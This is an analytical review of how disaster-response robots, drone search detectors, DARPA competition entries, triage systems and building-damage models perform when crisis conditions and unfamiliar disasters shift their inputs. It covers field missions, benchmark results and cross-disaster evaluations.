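### A chemical plant in Germany, 2024

Newer research robots carry lidar, thermal cameras and software that helps the operator interpret the surroundings, but an emergency can make all of that unusable, as a mission in November 2024 shows. Two weeks after a fire at a German chemical plant, a damaged reactor was found to contain an explosive gas that even a shock could have set off. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot opened a valve beside the reactor so that the plant could pump in a gas to make the reactor safe.

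The team had built a box of extra sensors and software for the robot but removed it before the mission. The box needed Wi-Fi, which they had no time to set up across the safety distance of more than 200 metres, and it was not protected against the corrosive air. A drone was supposed to provide a second view inside the building, but its crew aborted the flight because the radio signal did not penetrate the walls well enough.

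The operators had to rely on the manufacturer's three cameras and some lamps. They took about ten minutes to cover a short distance, and a member of the plant's crisis team helped them identify the reactor and valve on the screen. The robot then opened the valve with an extension that the plant's workshop had made. Radio limits and corrosion had ruled out advanced perception, so it played no part in this success and was never tested on unfamiliar images.

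The plant contained many unfamiliar objects, including a fire extinguisher and a pair of pliers that were both badly burned. Lichtenfeld and colleagues expect standard detectors to do worse on such objects because training data rarely contain them. They have not tested this, but are considering doing so with photographs of burned objects.

People have long complained about the gap between laboratory and field equipment. After an apartment block collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, Murphy asked why rescuers were no better off operationally than they had been 20 years earlier, according to Robotics 24/7's *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert*.

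### Software that looks for missing people

Drone searches provide more direct evidence about AI because some teams have used software to look for people in the images. A wide-area survey can produce 1,000 to 50,000 images. Someone normally has to inspect each one for a person who may be under a tree or covered in mud, a task searchers call "squinting".

By 2023, drones had helped save 1,002 people in 600 incidents, according to a count by DJI, the largest drone manufacturer. But in *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue*, Murphy and Manzini (2023) found only three real incidents in which searchers had used automatic detection. The software failed to find the missing people after floods in Texas in 2015 and in a search for a hiker in Japan in 2023. It succeeded in Poland in 2021, where the missing hiker was in the open, able to walk and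 in a normal posture.

There have been successes since then. In July 2025, Italian mountain rescuers found the body of a climber who had been missing on Monviso for ten months, after software picked out his red helmet in drone photographs. The helmet contrasted with the rock and snow, so he, like the Polish hiker, was relatively easy to see.

The Japanese search is the best documented. Patricia Wu-Murad disappeared on a forested mountain trail in April 2023, and drone teams collected 98.9 gigabytes of pictures and video. In *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, Manzini and Murphy (2023) trained a detector on HERIDAL, a public set of aerial photographs of people in wild terrain. On HERIDAL's test images, it found 91.4% of the people, and 82.8% of its detections were correct. This was about as good as any published method.

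In 18,759 images from the search, the detector flagged 1,377. People checked all of them and passed four to the search teams, but Wu-Murad was still missing when the paper came out. Many of the false alarms were rocks, bushes and branches.

False alarms like these could occur even if the detector worked as well in the search as in testing. Suppose it finds 91% of people and raises a false alarm in 7% of images. In 1,000 test images with one person each, it would make 910 correct reports and 70 false ones, so 93% of its reports would be correct. In 18,759 search images, only one of which contained a person, it would raise about 1,300 false alarms and make at most one correct report. Almost all the difference would come from how rarely people appear in the search images.

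The misses are stronger evidence of distribution shift. The detector routinely missed members of the search team who appeared in the footage. They were neither lost nor injured, so their condition probably doesn't explain the misses. The camera's height and angle are more likely reasons. People in HERIDAL are about 64 pixels across on average, and the same person would be only about 32 pixels across from twice the height. HERIDAL's pictures also look straight down, while the search footage included many slanted views. The higher detection threshold, 0.6 for the search images compared with 0.5 for the test, may also explain part of the increase in misses. Manzini and Murphy don't give a miss rate for the search to compare with the 8.6% in the test.

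Wu-Murad can't be counted as a miss, because nobody knows whether she appears in any of the images. Dense trees hid much of the ground, and the drones seem to have covered only part of the area. People who inspected the footage with Loc8, a program that searches for unusual colours, didn't find her either.

A missing person would probably be harder to detect than a member of the search team. People in the public datasets often wear bright, clean clothes and stand in the open, and some hold drone controllers, whereas missing people are often muddy and tend to seek shelter. These differences are crisis-correlated shift because they come from being lost or hurt. The camera's height and angle, by contrast, are partly the searchers' choice.

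Murphy and Manzini therefore recommend changing how drones collect images as well as how engineers train the models. They advise crews to take still photographs straight down, from a constant height above the ground that is the same as in the training data, and around midday if possible to reduce shadows. This would make the search images more like the detector's training images. It would not help where trees block the view, and crews can't fly this way along cliffs.

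Even an imperfect detector can save searchers a lot of work. One in Japan cut the number of images to inspect by 93%, though a detector like this could discard the only picture of the missing person. The chance of that would be about 9% if the person were as easy to detect as those in the test images, but it could be far higher for someone injured under a tree.

Rubble is a harder problem because a camera above it can't record someone buried underneath, though sound and scent can still reach the surface. FireRescue1's *‘We’re not going to stop’* (2026) reports that when a building collapsed in Brooklyn in November 2026, rescuers heard a voice and got an alert from a search dog, then dug survivors out.

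## What did the DARPA robot competitions show about perception?

Competition organisers set up the course themselves, so they can count what a robot misses, which is rarely possible at a real disaster. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has run three large rescue-robot competitions since the Fukushima accident. The Robotics Challenge ended in 2015 with an outdoor contest in daylight. The Subterranean Challenge then sent robots into dark tunnels with dust and smoke. In the Triage Challenge, which ended in November 2026, robots had to find casualties and assess their injuries.

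### The Robotics Challenge

At Fukushima, radiation forced some workers to turn back before they could open a vent valve by hand. DARPA wanted robots that could do such jobs in buildings made for people. *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015) reports that 23 teams took part in the two-day final. Each robot had an hour to drive a small vehicle, get out, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Three teams completed all eight tasks, and the winner, Team KAIST of South Korea, took less than 45 minutes.

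The operators worked out of sight of the course. DARPA restricted each robot's radio link while it was indoors, to imitate the interference inside a damaged building. A link of 9,600 bits per second stayed on throughout, but it would take 50 seconds to send a 60-kilobyte photograph. A faster link worked only in short bursts, with gaps of up to 30 seconds. DARPA hoped these limits would push teams to build robots that could recognise things and act for themselves.

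Most teams had a remote operator recognise and locate each object, and many then used software to refine its position and measure its size from camera and lidar data. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report this in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, which collects the teams' own accounts of what went wrong. *No Falls, No Resets*, by the same researchers, describes the method used by WPI-CMU, the team most of them belonged to. The operator scribbled with a mouse over part of a picture or a lidar scan, and the software turned the scribble into the outline of an object.

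The final therefore tested automatic recognition very little. All of the top six teams made major operator errors, each of which led to a fall, a long delay, a failed task or a "reset", in which people had to rescue the robot. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that the operators were responsible for both the robots' good performance and many of their failures. But marking the wrong spot on a valve is a perception error as well as an operator error, and the accounts don't include a count of such errors.

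The teams relied heavily on people because many teams consisted mainly of specialists in hardware and control, who used standard vision software and got mediocre results from it. The radio link was slow but permanent, so an operator could make up for this.

### Small differences from rehearsal

The clearest perception failure in the accounts involved the robot of AIST-NEDO, a Japanese team. Its estimate of the ground's height was wrong by 4 centimetres, and the robot fell as it came off the rough terrain. A walking robot plans each step for a particular ground height. If the ground is lower than expected, the software starts shifting the robot's weight onto the foot before it lands, and if the ground is higher, the foot lands too early. An error of just over one degree in a sensor's assumed tilt is enough to make its measurement of the ground 2 metres ahead wrong by 4 centimetres.

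Other robots ran into differences from practice that had little to do with perception. KAIST had trouble because the drill bit at the final was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. WPI-CMU had to change several settings that had been stable in its replica of the course, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first time. Three teams had software bugs that extensive tests in simulation and on replica courses had not revealed.

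Atkeson and colleagues had met the same problem in Learning Locomotion, an earlier DARPA project with small four-legged robots. Behaviours that worked perfectly in their laboratories became erratic or failed on an "identical" set-up at a DARPA test site. The researchers don't say what differed, but it could have been the friction of the surface, the calibration of the sensors or something nobody thought to measure.

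These accounts are strong evidence that small changes from rehearsal can matter a great deal, since several experienced teams had practised on close copies of the course and still had trouble. We can't tell from them how often small changes matter, because teams had no reason to report the many differences that caused no problem. Some behaviours transferred well. For example, WPI-CMU's robot got out of the vehicle on all four of its attempts at the final, including rehearsals.

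The final is weak evidence about perception in a crisis. There was no fire, the air was clear, and the teams knew nearly all the tasks in advance, so most of them didn't program their robots to handle much variation. Even in these conditions, a robot could fall after a small error. Robots might do worse in rubble and smoke, but the final didn't measure how much worse. Atkeson and colleagues thought that none of the robots could have coped with a site as difficult as Fukushima.

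They also argue that robots like these could improve greatly with "super-human sensing", meaning more sensors in more places, such as cameras on the wrists and knees, and skin that detects contact. Some of their experience supports this. When WPI-CMU's robot took a bad step on the rough terrain, the operators stopped it, saw through a knee camera that its foot was straddling two blocks, and worked out a way to recover without a fall. Extra viewpoints might also have helped the robots at the World Trade Center, which got caught on obstacles just outside the camera's view.

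However, no team ran the course both with and without the additional sensors, so the size of the benefit is a matter of judgement. Atkeson and colleagues expected a greater benefit from improving how people and robots work together, and most of their proposals concern balance and contact. Thick smoke obscures the view of a camera on the knee as much as one on the head, so more sensors would help with information loss only if some of them worked at other wavelengths or by touch.

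### Searching underground

The Subterranean Challenge ran from 2018 to 2021 and came much closer to emergency conditions. Its robots had no daylight or satellite navigation, and rock and concrete blocked their radio signals. DARPA placed objects such as backpacks, drills, fire extinguishers, mobile phones and heated mannequins in research mines near Pittsburgh, an unfinished nuclear power plant and, for the final, a cavern in Kentucky. Some stretches had dust or artificial smoke, and the robots' wheels and rotors stirred up more dust.

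A team earned a point if it correctly named an object's type and placed it within 5 metres of its true position. DARPA limited the number of reports, so teams couldn't simply guess. *CMU, OSU team wins first event in DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Spice, 2019) describes the contest in the mines, where each team sent in its robots four times. The winner, Team Explorer, scored 25 of a possible 40 points over two courses. At the power plant, the best team scored 16 of 40. In the final, Team CERBERUS and the team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, both scored 23 of 40, and CERBERUS won on a tiebreak.

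The best robots therefore failed to score on about two fifths of the objects in the final, but this fraction is not the error rate of their perception systems, because a robot had to reach an object, recognise it and place it accurately on the map to score. Suppose a team's robots reached 80% of the 40 objects, recognised 90% of those, and placed 80% of the recognised objects within 5 metres of their true positions. The team would score 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 40, or about 23 points. A team that reached only 23 objects but recognised and placed all of them correctly would score the same.

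Placing objects accurately on a map is difficult underground. Each team aligned its map with markers that DARPA had surveyed at the entrance. If the alignment was off by 0.6 degrees, an object 500 metres away would appear about 5 metres from its true position, and the team would lose the point even if it had identified the object correctly.

Position errors also grow as a robot travels. The software estimates movement by comparing each lidar scan with earlier ones. In a long, smooth tunnel, the walls look the same in every scan, so the software has trouble estimating how far the robot has moved forward. This happens even in clean air, and smoke and dust make it worse, as they did for the lidar-guided robot in generator smoke.

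The leading teams still relied mainly on lidar, together with motion sensors, for their maps. Some also estimated position from ordinary or thermal cameras, in case the lidar scans became unusable. To find objects, the robots carried lamps and cameras, and detection software picked out pictures likely to show them. A single human supervisor could check these pictures and decide what to report. The robots could also detect phones by their radio signals and a simulated gas leak with a chemical sensor.

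This was a real advance on the 2015 Robotics Challenge. The robots explored for long periods without help, and their software did much of the searching that operators had done in 2015. Darkness alone didn't stop them, since lidar and lamps supply their own light. The effect of smoke and dust is much less clear because the scores don't separate objects in clear air from those in smoke. A robot that missed a backpack because it turned back at a smoky passage would lose the same point as one that drove past a backpack in good light.

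### Finding and assessing casualties

Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently they need treatment. In the Triage Challenge, drones search from above while ground robots approach each person to look for injuries, check whether they respond and measure their pulse and breathing from a distance. DARPA lists smoke, partly or completely hidden casualties and extreme lighting among the test conditions.

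The most detailed results are in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026), by Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues. Their team, Chiron, came fourth of 11 in the first event, in September 2024, at a disaster training centre in Georgia. The casualties were volunteers and realistic mannequins, some under debris or inside vehicles, and the course had fog, dust and background noise. Chiron analysed two runs with 20 casualties in all. According to *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025), the runs simulated an open battlefield and an ambushed convoy, and each lasted up to 30 minutes.

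The robots had to report nine findings for each casualty. Separate programs assessed bleeding, breathing, wounds and alertness, and often returned no answer. The team therefore added a Bayesian network, a model that stores how likely one condition is given another. Three emergency-medicine experts helped set it up. If the robot detected an amputated leg, for example, the network would infer that severe bleeding was very likely, even if no camera had recorded blood. The table compares the results for the 20 casualties.

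| Finding | Answers from perception alone | Correct | Answers with the network | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 12 | 6 | 19 | 12 |
| Breathing difficulty | 6 | 5 | 19 | 16 |
| Head injury | 0 | 0 | 19 | 15 |
| Torso injury | 0 | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| Leg injury | 14 | 8 | 19 | 11 |
| Arm injury | 14 | 3 | 19 | 8 |
| Eyes | 1 | 0 | 19 | 8 |
| Movement | 0 | 0 | 19 | 8 |
| Speech | 8 | 3 | 19 | 7 |
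| All | 55 of 180 | 25 | 171 of 180 | 96 |

The robots located 19 of the 20 casualties but were much worse at assessing them. Perception alone got only 14% of the findings right, mostly because it gave no answer for 69% of them. When it did answer, it was right 46% of the time. It did particularly poorly on arm injuries, where only 3 of 14 answers were correct, fewer than expected from guessing at random among "normal", "wound" and "amputation".

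The network raised the share of correct findings from 14% to 53% without any new information from the sensors. The perception system produced no findings on head injuries, yet the network got 15 of 19 right. If most of the casualties had no head injury, a program that always answered "normal" would also have done well. Random choices among the permitted answers would get about 39% of all findings right, so 53% is a smaller achievement than the rise from 14% suggests. Filling gaps this way can help a medic who needs some answer quickly, but it can also hide that the robot never had a view of the wound.

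The 14% also can't be attributed to fog and dust, because Rusiecki and colleagues report no runs in clear air for comparison. The system might have done almost as badly without fog or dust. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* calls for tests of how well the method works in smoke, dust and debris.

Measuring pulse and breathing shows more directly how an injured person's condition and surroundings can interfere with a measurement. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing et al., 2025) describes the robots used by PRONTO, the University of Pennsylvania's team. One method measures pulse by filming a person's skin for ten seconds, or about 300 frames. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin and slightly changes how much green light it absorbs, so the software looks for a regular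 rise and fall in the green part of the image. The method failed in low light or without a clear view of skin. At a disaster, dust, blood, blankets or debris may cover most of a person's skin.

Radar needs neither light nor bare skin. It detects chest movement, but a heartbeat moves the chest by less than a millimetre. Any other movement is far larger, and Hughes and colleagues found that it masked the signal. People who are in pain or short of breath may not lie still, so the radar can fail because of the injury it is there to assess, which is a crisis-correlated shift in the person rather than in the air.

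Injuries can also make a person harder to detect. In May 2025, an engineer from RoboScout, the University of Maryland's team, said that robots miss casualties who look unlike those in their training data, such as people who are half buried or missing a limb. This is a practitioner's observation without numbers, but the University of Maryland reports that RoboScout went on to win an award for finding the most casualties in that autumn's event.

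### A plane crash by day and an ambush by night

The second event, in autumn 2025, allows a rough comparison of how teams performed in daylight and darkness. They responded to simulations of a plane crash by day and a convoy attack at night. DARPA added up each team's correct findings and subtracted penalties for wrong ones. The table gives results from DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* for the seven teams that scored in both runs.

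| Team | Day | Night | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 | 192 | −64% |
| RoboScout | 383 | 247 | −36% |
| PRONTO | 321 | 162 | −50% |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 | 279 | +4% |
| Chiron | 176 | 181 | +3% |
| UAS-DTU | 109 | 278 | +155% |
| AIR TAGS | 33 | 110 | +233% |

Together, the seven teams scored 21% less at night. The two runs also differed in their layout and casualties, and may have differed in their maximum possible scores, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of darkness alone. Chance could also explain part of the pattern, because a team that has an unusually good first run will tend to do less well in the next one, whatever the light.

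The rankings changed between the day and night runs. DART was far ahead by day but fourth at night, and PRONTO fell from third to sixth. The rank correlation between the two runs is only 0.21, where 1 means that the teams finished in the same order and 0 means no relation. This is weak evidence, with only seven teams and one run each by day and at night, but a buyer who had only the daytime scores could easily have chosen the wrong system for the night.

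Some teams had prepared for darkness. PRONTO's drone carried a thermal camera for night flights, with a detector trained on thermal images, and its ground robots combined several exposures into one brighter picture. PRONTO's score still halved, although the published results don't show whether the cause was detection, the assessment of injuries or something mechanical. But DARPA credited one team with detecting vital signs and injuries despite impaired visibility.

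Scores from different years are even harder to compare, because DARPA changed both the tasks and how it calculated the totals. In 2024, 13 of the 33 runs scored zero. In 2025, seven of nine teams scored in both runs. Getting more robots to work at all is an improvement, but a zero may reflect a broken robot or a lost connection rather than poor perception. Chiron left its third run in 2024 out of its analysis because hardware had failed before the robots set off.

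Both events took place at the same training centre in Georgia, where PRONTO had also tested its robots in March 2025. PRONTO trained its drone's daytime detector partly on images from its own flights. Such practice is sensible, but it makes the robots' surroundings more familiar than a real disaster site would be.

### The 2026 final

DARPA moved the final to Disaster City, a training site in Texas, in November 2026. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes a better way to test the robots' abilities separately. Teams first went through four tests, called gates. In one, the robots had 15 minutes to find as many casualties as possible, with more points for early finds and a deduction for each false alarm. In another, they received the casualties' positions in advance and had five minutes to identify the severely injured, so failing to find someone couldn't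 lower the score. The remaining gates tested how well the robots assessed injuries in detail and measured pulse and breathing.

Teams that passed could then work alongside human medics in low light, smoke and fire. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, describes a simulated tornado that struck an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped in cars, and others were walking around and calling for help. RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots.

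DART won three of the four gates, including the one for finding casualties, while RoboScout won only the gate for pulse and breathing. DART still came second overall, which was possible because the grand prize depended on much more than perception. Half of the main score came from how quickly and accurately the machines found and classified casualties. The other half came from how many severely injured people the medics treated in time and how well the team chose whom to evacuate. Teams also got 15 bonus points if their machines worked autonomously at least 60% of the time.

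DARPA has announced the winners and prizes but no scores, so we can't yet tell how many of the 54 casualties the robots found, or whether they missed more of those in smoke than of those in the open. The results also don't include a score for medics working without robots, so we can't tell how much the robots helped.

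## Do damage-assessment models work on the next disaster?

After a hurricane or an earthquake, emergency managers need to know within a day or two which buildings are damaged and how badly. Damage-assessment models estimate this from satellite or drone images. Most take building outlines from an existing map or find the buildings in an image from before the disaster. They then use an image taken afterwards to grade each building from undamaged to destroyed.

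Researchers have labels for hundreds of thousands of buildings from past disasters, so they can measure a model's error rate on a disaster it was not trained on. This is the most direct test of crisis-correlated shift available, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the emergency. A new disaster brings new kinds of damage, but it usually also strikes a different region and is photographed by a different camera, and those changes would cause errors even without an emergency. The models are also used only after disasters, so the test compares new disasters with familiar ones, with no ordinary conditions as a baseline.

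### Two collections of damaged buildings

In *xBD* (2019), Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues presented what is still the standard dataset. It contains 850,736 labelled buildings in satellite images from before and after 19 disasters, and it was the basis for a competition called xView2. People graded the buildings from the images on the four-level Joint Damage Scale:

| Grade | Visible signs |
|---|---|
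| No damage | No water, burn marks or structural damage |
| Minor damage | Partly burnt, roof elements missing, visible cracks, water around the building or lava nearby |
| Major damage | Part of a wall or roof collapsed, or water, mud or lava closing in |
| Destroyed | Scorched, collapsed, covered by water or mud, or gone |

The grades overlap for floods, since a house with water around it could count as having minor or major damage.

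The largest drone dataset, *CRASAR-U-DROIDs* (2024), uses the same scale for 21,716 buildings in ten US disasters, including six hurricanes, a wildfire and the Surfside apartment collapse. A pool of 130 people graded the buildings, and reviewers checked the grades in two stages. Each pixel in a drone image typically covers 2 to 5 centimetres of ground, compared with 30 to 80 centimetres in a satellite image. A house 10 metres wide is 20 pixels across in a satellite image at 50 centimetres per pixel, and more than 300 in a drone image at 3 centimetres.

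### Familiar disasters and new ones

*Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models have a macro-F1 score of about 0.80 on xBD's official test images. Macro-F1 combines misses and false alarms into a score between 0 and 1 for each damage grade, then averages those scores. However, *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) points out that the test images come from the same disasters as the training images. A model trained on most of a burnt town already has information about the local roofs, the camera and the share of houses that burned when researchers test it on the rest. When the training and test images came from different disasters, neither the xView2 winner nor a simpler model generalised well.

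Leave-one-disaster-out evaluation removes the advantage a model gets from training on images of the same disasters it is tested on. With 19 disasters, researchers train a model on 18, test it on the other, and repeat until each disaster has been left out once. If the average score is much lower than when they divide the images into training and test sets at random, the model has learned patterns that hold only for particular disasters.

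Shibli, Nascetti and Ban (2026) made this comparison with four large vision models in *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment*. They left the models unchanged and trained a simple classifier on their outputs to decide whether an image contained any damaged building. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the classifier's accuracy on images with damage and its accuracy on images without, so guessing scores 0.5. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.807 to 0.638 on xBD and from 0.818 to 0.568 on BRIGHT, a dataset that pairs an ordinary satellite image from before each disaster with a radar image from after it. The classifiers lost more than half of their advantage over guessing on xBD and nearly four fifths on BRIGHT.

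People graded xBD's buildings from the same images the models are given, so damage that nobody could see counts as no damage. Information loss therefore probably explains little of the gap on xBD, and unfamiliarity is the better explanation. The gap may be a different size for specialised models, though. Shibli and colleagues shrank each image to 224 pixels across, which leaves a 10-metre house only four or five pixels wide. This may have made the classifiers rely on the general look of a town.

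*Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder task. Teams in the 2026 BRIGHT Challenge had to outline every building and grade it as intact, damaged or destroyed. The final used two 2025 disasters absent from the training data, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica. The score was mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is stricter than the mAP50 used for object detectors. The team that did best on familiar disasters scored 0.513 on those and 0.069 on the new ones. The winner on the new disasters scored 0.182.

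| Model | Score | Familiar disasters | New disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| General vision models, xBD | Balanced accuracy | 0.807 | 0.638 |
| General vision models, BRIGHT | Balanced accuracy | 0.818 | 0.568 |
| Challenge team that led on familiar disasters | mAP | 0.513 | 0.069 |
| Challenge runner-up, in its own tests | mAP | 0.267 | 0.148 |
| Challenge organisers' basic model | mAP | 0.184 | 0.021 |

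Teams could submit up to 20 entries a day for the familiar disasters, so the leaders may have tuned their models to that test. But the organisers' basic model, trained with default settings, lost 89% of its score on the new disasters. Teams' rankings on familiar and new disasters had a correlation of only 0.35, so scores on past disasters were poor predictors of scores on new ones.

The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only two new disasters. Part of the drop reflects a changed mix of damage grades, since average precision depends on how common each grade is. Most buildings in the new disasters were damaged or destroyed, and the leading teams' average precision for intact buildings was only about 0.1.

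In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) trained eight models on drone images of six disasters from CRASAR-U-DROIDs and tested them on the other four. The best model had a macro-F1 of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random answers. The test disasters included a wildfire and a tornado outbreak, hazards absent from the training data. There is no comparable score for disasters the models were trained on, and the 0.80 on xBD can't be used instead because the images are so different.

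### Which changes do the most harm?

No study here changes one factor at a time, so a firm ranking of the factors isn't possible. The type of hazard seems to matter a lot because it changes the mix of damage grades. In the BRIGHT Challenge, 65% of buildings in the wildfire area were destroyed, while 55% of those in the hurricane area were damaged but still standing. Only the winning team scored above 0.1 on the wildfire. Its software identified the type of disaster, then, for wildfires, lowered the threshold for "destroyed" and raised the one for "damaged".

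No single damage grade is always the hardest to predict. When the challenge's runner-up tested its model on a disaster left out of training, the model scored close to zero on "damaged". But in the final, every leading team did best on "damaged", with an average precision of roughly 0.24 to 0.34. Chen and colleagues conclude that a grade's score depends as much on the mix of grades in a disaster, and how well a model is adjusted to that mix, as on the grade itself.

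The effects of region, building style and season are harder to separate. Chen and colleagues note that their two new disasters differed from the training data in geography, season and sensor at once. Snow that falls between the two images can change how every roof looks, damaged or not. A slanted viewing angle also shifts roofs sideways relative to the ground. In images of İslahiye, a Turkish town hit by the February 2023 earthquakes, buildings appeared up to 5 metres from their mapped outlines.

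Thick cloud completely hides the ground in optical satellite images. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), a report on Microsoft's damage-mapping platform, reports that cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings in satellite images of Jamaica's Black River area after Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025. Radar works through cloud and smoke, but a model then has to compare two very different kinds of image, and most BRIGHT Challenge entries did this poorly.

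### Judging a building by its neighbours

Damage is usually clustered, so a model can score well by rating a building on the damage around it. *xFBD* (2022) tested for this by blending single damaged buildings into images of intact neighbourhoods, and found that the five best xView2 entries largely failed to detect the damage.

Guo and colleagues tested nine models on real buildings, and every model missed between 32% and 50% of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones. Those buildings might be harder to recognise wherever they stood, so the researchers also cut buildings out of their images and pasted them, unchanged, onto empty ground elsewhere. In disasters other than floods, when the researchers pasted a damaged building among intact ones, seven of the models still called it damaged in only 11 to 23% of cases. When they pasted an intact building among heavily damaged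 ones, those models called it damaged in 73 to 87% of cases.

Pasting leaves an artificial edge that could confuse a model, but this is probably not the main cause of the errors. A model that received only the building and a narrow rim around it got about 90% of the moved damaged buildings right. But the same model missed 38 to 46% of real isolated buildings that were destroyed, so the surrounding neighbourhood does not explain all the errors. Isolated damage is rare in training data and may look different from the debris of a flattened street.

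A model's reliance on neighbouring buildings matters for the next disaster because damage is more clustered in some disasters than in others. In xBD, excluding floods, 10% of damaged buildings stand among mostly intact ones, compared with 43% in İslahiye. Suppose a model misses 40% of these isolated damaged buildings and 5% of other damaged buildings. Its overall miss rate would be 8.5% at xBD's level of clustering and 20% at İslahiye's, even if every building looked exactly like one in the training data.

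Training on artificial examples did not fix this. A model trained on pasted buildings found 88% of them in tests but was no better on real buildings that differed from their neighbours. Guo and colleagues reduced errors on such buildings by 8 to 18% by adding two models, one that receives only the building and one trained with swapped surroundings. They turned the added models off for floods, because the Joint Damage Scale defines flood damage partly by the water around a building.

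### Hurricanes Debby and Helene

In 2024, Florida's emergency teams used the best of the eight drone models after Hurricanes Debby and Helene. This was the first known use of such a model on drone images during a disaster response. The model graded 415 buildings, mostly in rural areas, in about 18 minutes. Researchers inspected all the results before passing them to emergency managers.

Getting the images to the computer took much longer. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning* that the images typically arrived about a day after the flights, because wireless links at the disaster sites were slow and other tasks had priority. In one case, a team had to carry the data out by hand.

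The slow links also made the images less like the training data. To save time, a team shrank its images of Dekle Beach, a small coastal community, to about 25 centimetres per pixel before sending them. The researchers judged the model's results invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution images, 82.6% of the grades changed. This is an indirect form of crisis-correlated shift, because conditions at the disaster site limited the connection, which led the team to reduce the resolution.

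Misaligned maps also caused problems, because the model grades whatever lies inside each building's mapped outline. If the outline is a few metres off, the model may grade a garden or a road. At Dekle Beach, researchers corrected the outlines of 46 buildings by hand, and 39.1% of the grades changed. That percentage matches 18 of the 46 buildings, so it probably comes from this one small sample. It also measures how many grades changed, not how many were wrong. In the larger test on four unseen disasters, misalignment lowered the best model's macro-F1 only from 0.554 to 0.524.

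There is no published error rate for the grades delivered during the two hurricanes. The 91 emergency workers who later trained on the system asked only one question about how the model had been evaluated and were more interested in whether its output fitted their existing software. A companion model for roads could map about 3 square miles in five minutes. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) reports that users immediately inspected damage the model flagged but largely ignored roads it marked as clear. They would therefore have caught most false alarms but could easily have overlooked a blocked road that the model missed.

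### When the labels disagree

Accuracy on these datasets means agreement with grades that people assigned from images, and those grades depend on which images they saw. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compares grades from drone and satellite images of the same 15,814 buildings after three hurricanes. The grades differed for at least 29% of buildings, even when the researchers used whichever satellite view agreed best with the drone. Grades from two satellite views of the same building differed in only 7.4% of cases, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain the disagreement between drone and satellite grades.

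The satellite and drone grades disagreed mostly about partial damage. The satellite grades included far fewer buildings with minor or major damage, but about the same number of destroyed ones. This fits the difference in resolution, since a collapsed house is still visible at 50 centimetres per pixel but a few missing roof tiles are not. A model could match the satellite grades perfectly and still disagree with the drone grades on three buildings in ten.

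The drone grades may be wrong too, because neither set came from an inspection on the ground. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, people misgraded houses in Lake Charles, Louisiana, from drone images, which led to the demolition of houses that could have been repaired.

Checks on the ground have had mixed results. After a tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in 2023, a model built by Robinson and colleagues found 80% of the damaged buildings, and 86% of its reports of damage were correct. An outside evaluation of their damage map for the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey found that it identified only 43% of damaged health facilities, although it correctly marked 94% of the undamaged ones as undamaged. An earthquake can wreck the inside of a building and leave the roof intact, and the map also left out rubble that had fallen outside a building's outline.

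These problems limit how much a rescue team can conclude from any accuracy figure, but they don't explain why models score lower on new disasters than on familiar ones in xBD, because both scores are based on the same labels.

### General vision-language models

Vision-language models can answer written questions about images, and their broad training might help them with an unfamiliar disaster. In *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery*, Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, without training them for the task. The researchers compared the two with four satellite-image models trained for each question and with their own system, SIREN, which grades individual buildings and roads and then counts them. The table shows the average error in the count for each pair of images.

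| Method | Damaged buildings | Destroyed buildings | Blocked road segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 2.90 | 1.13 | 0.39 |
| Best satellite-image model | 3.15 | 1.31 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.74 | 1.84 | 0.42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.97 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| Always answering zero | 9.31 | 3.27 | 0.73 |

Claude counted blocked roads better than all four trained satellite-image models but was clearly worse on buildings. GPT-6.1 Sol did worse on roads than a program that always answers zero. To answer eight questions about 100 square kilometres, Claude would need about 1.5 hours and GPT-6.1 Sol about 4 hours, while SIREN would need about 1.6 minutes. An agency could shorten these times by sending many requests at once.

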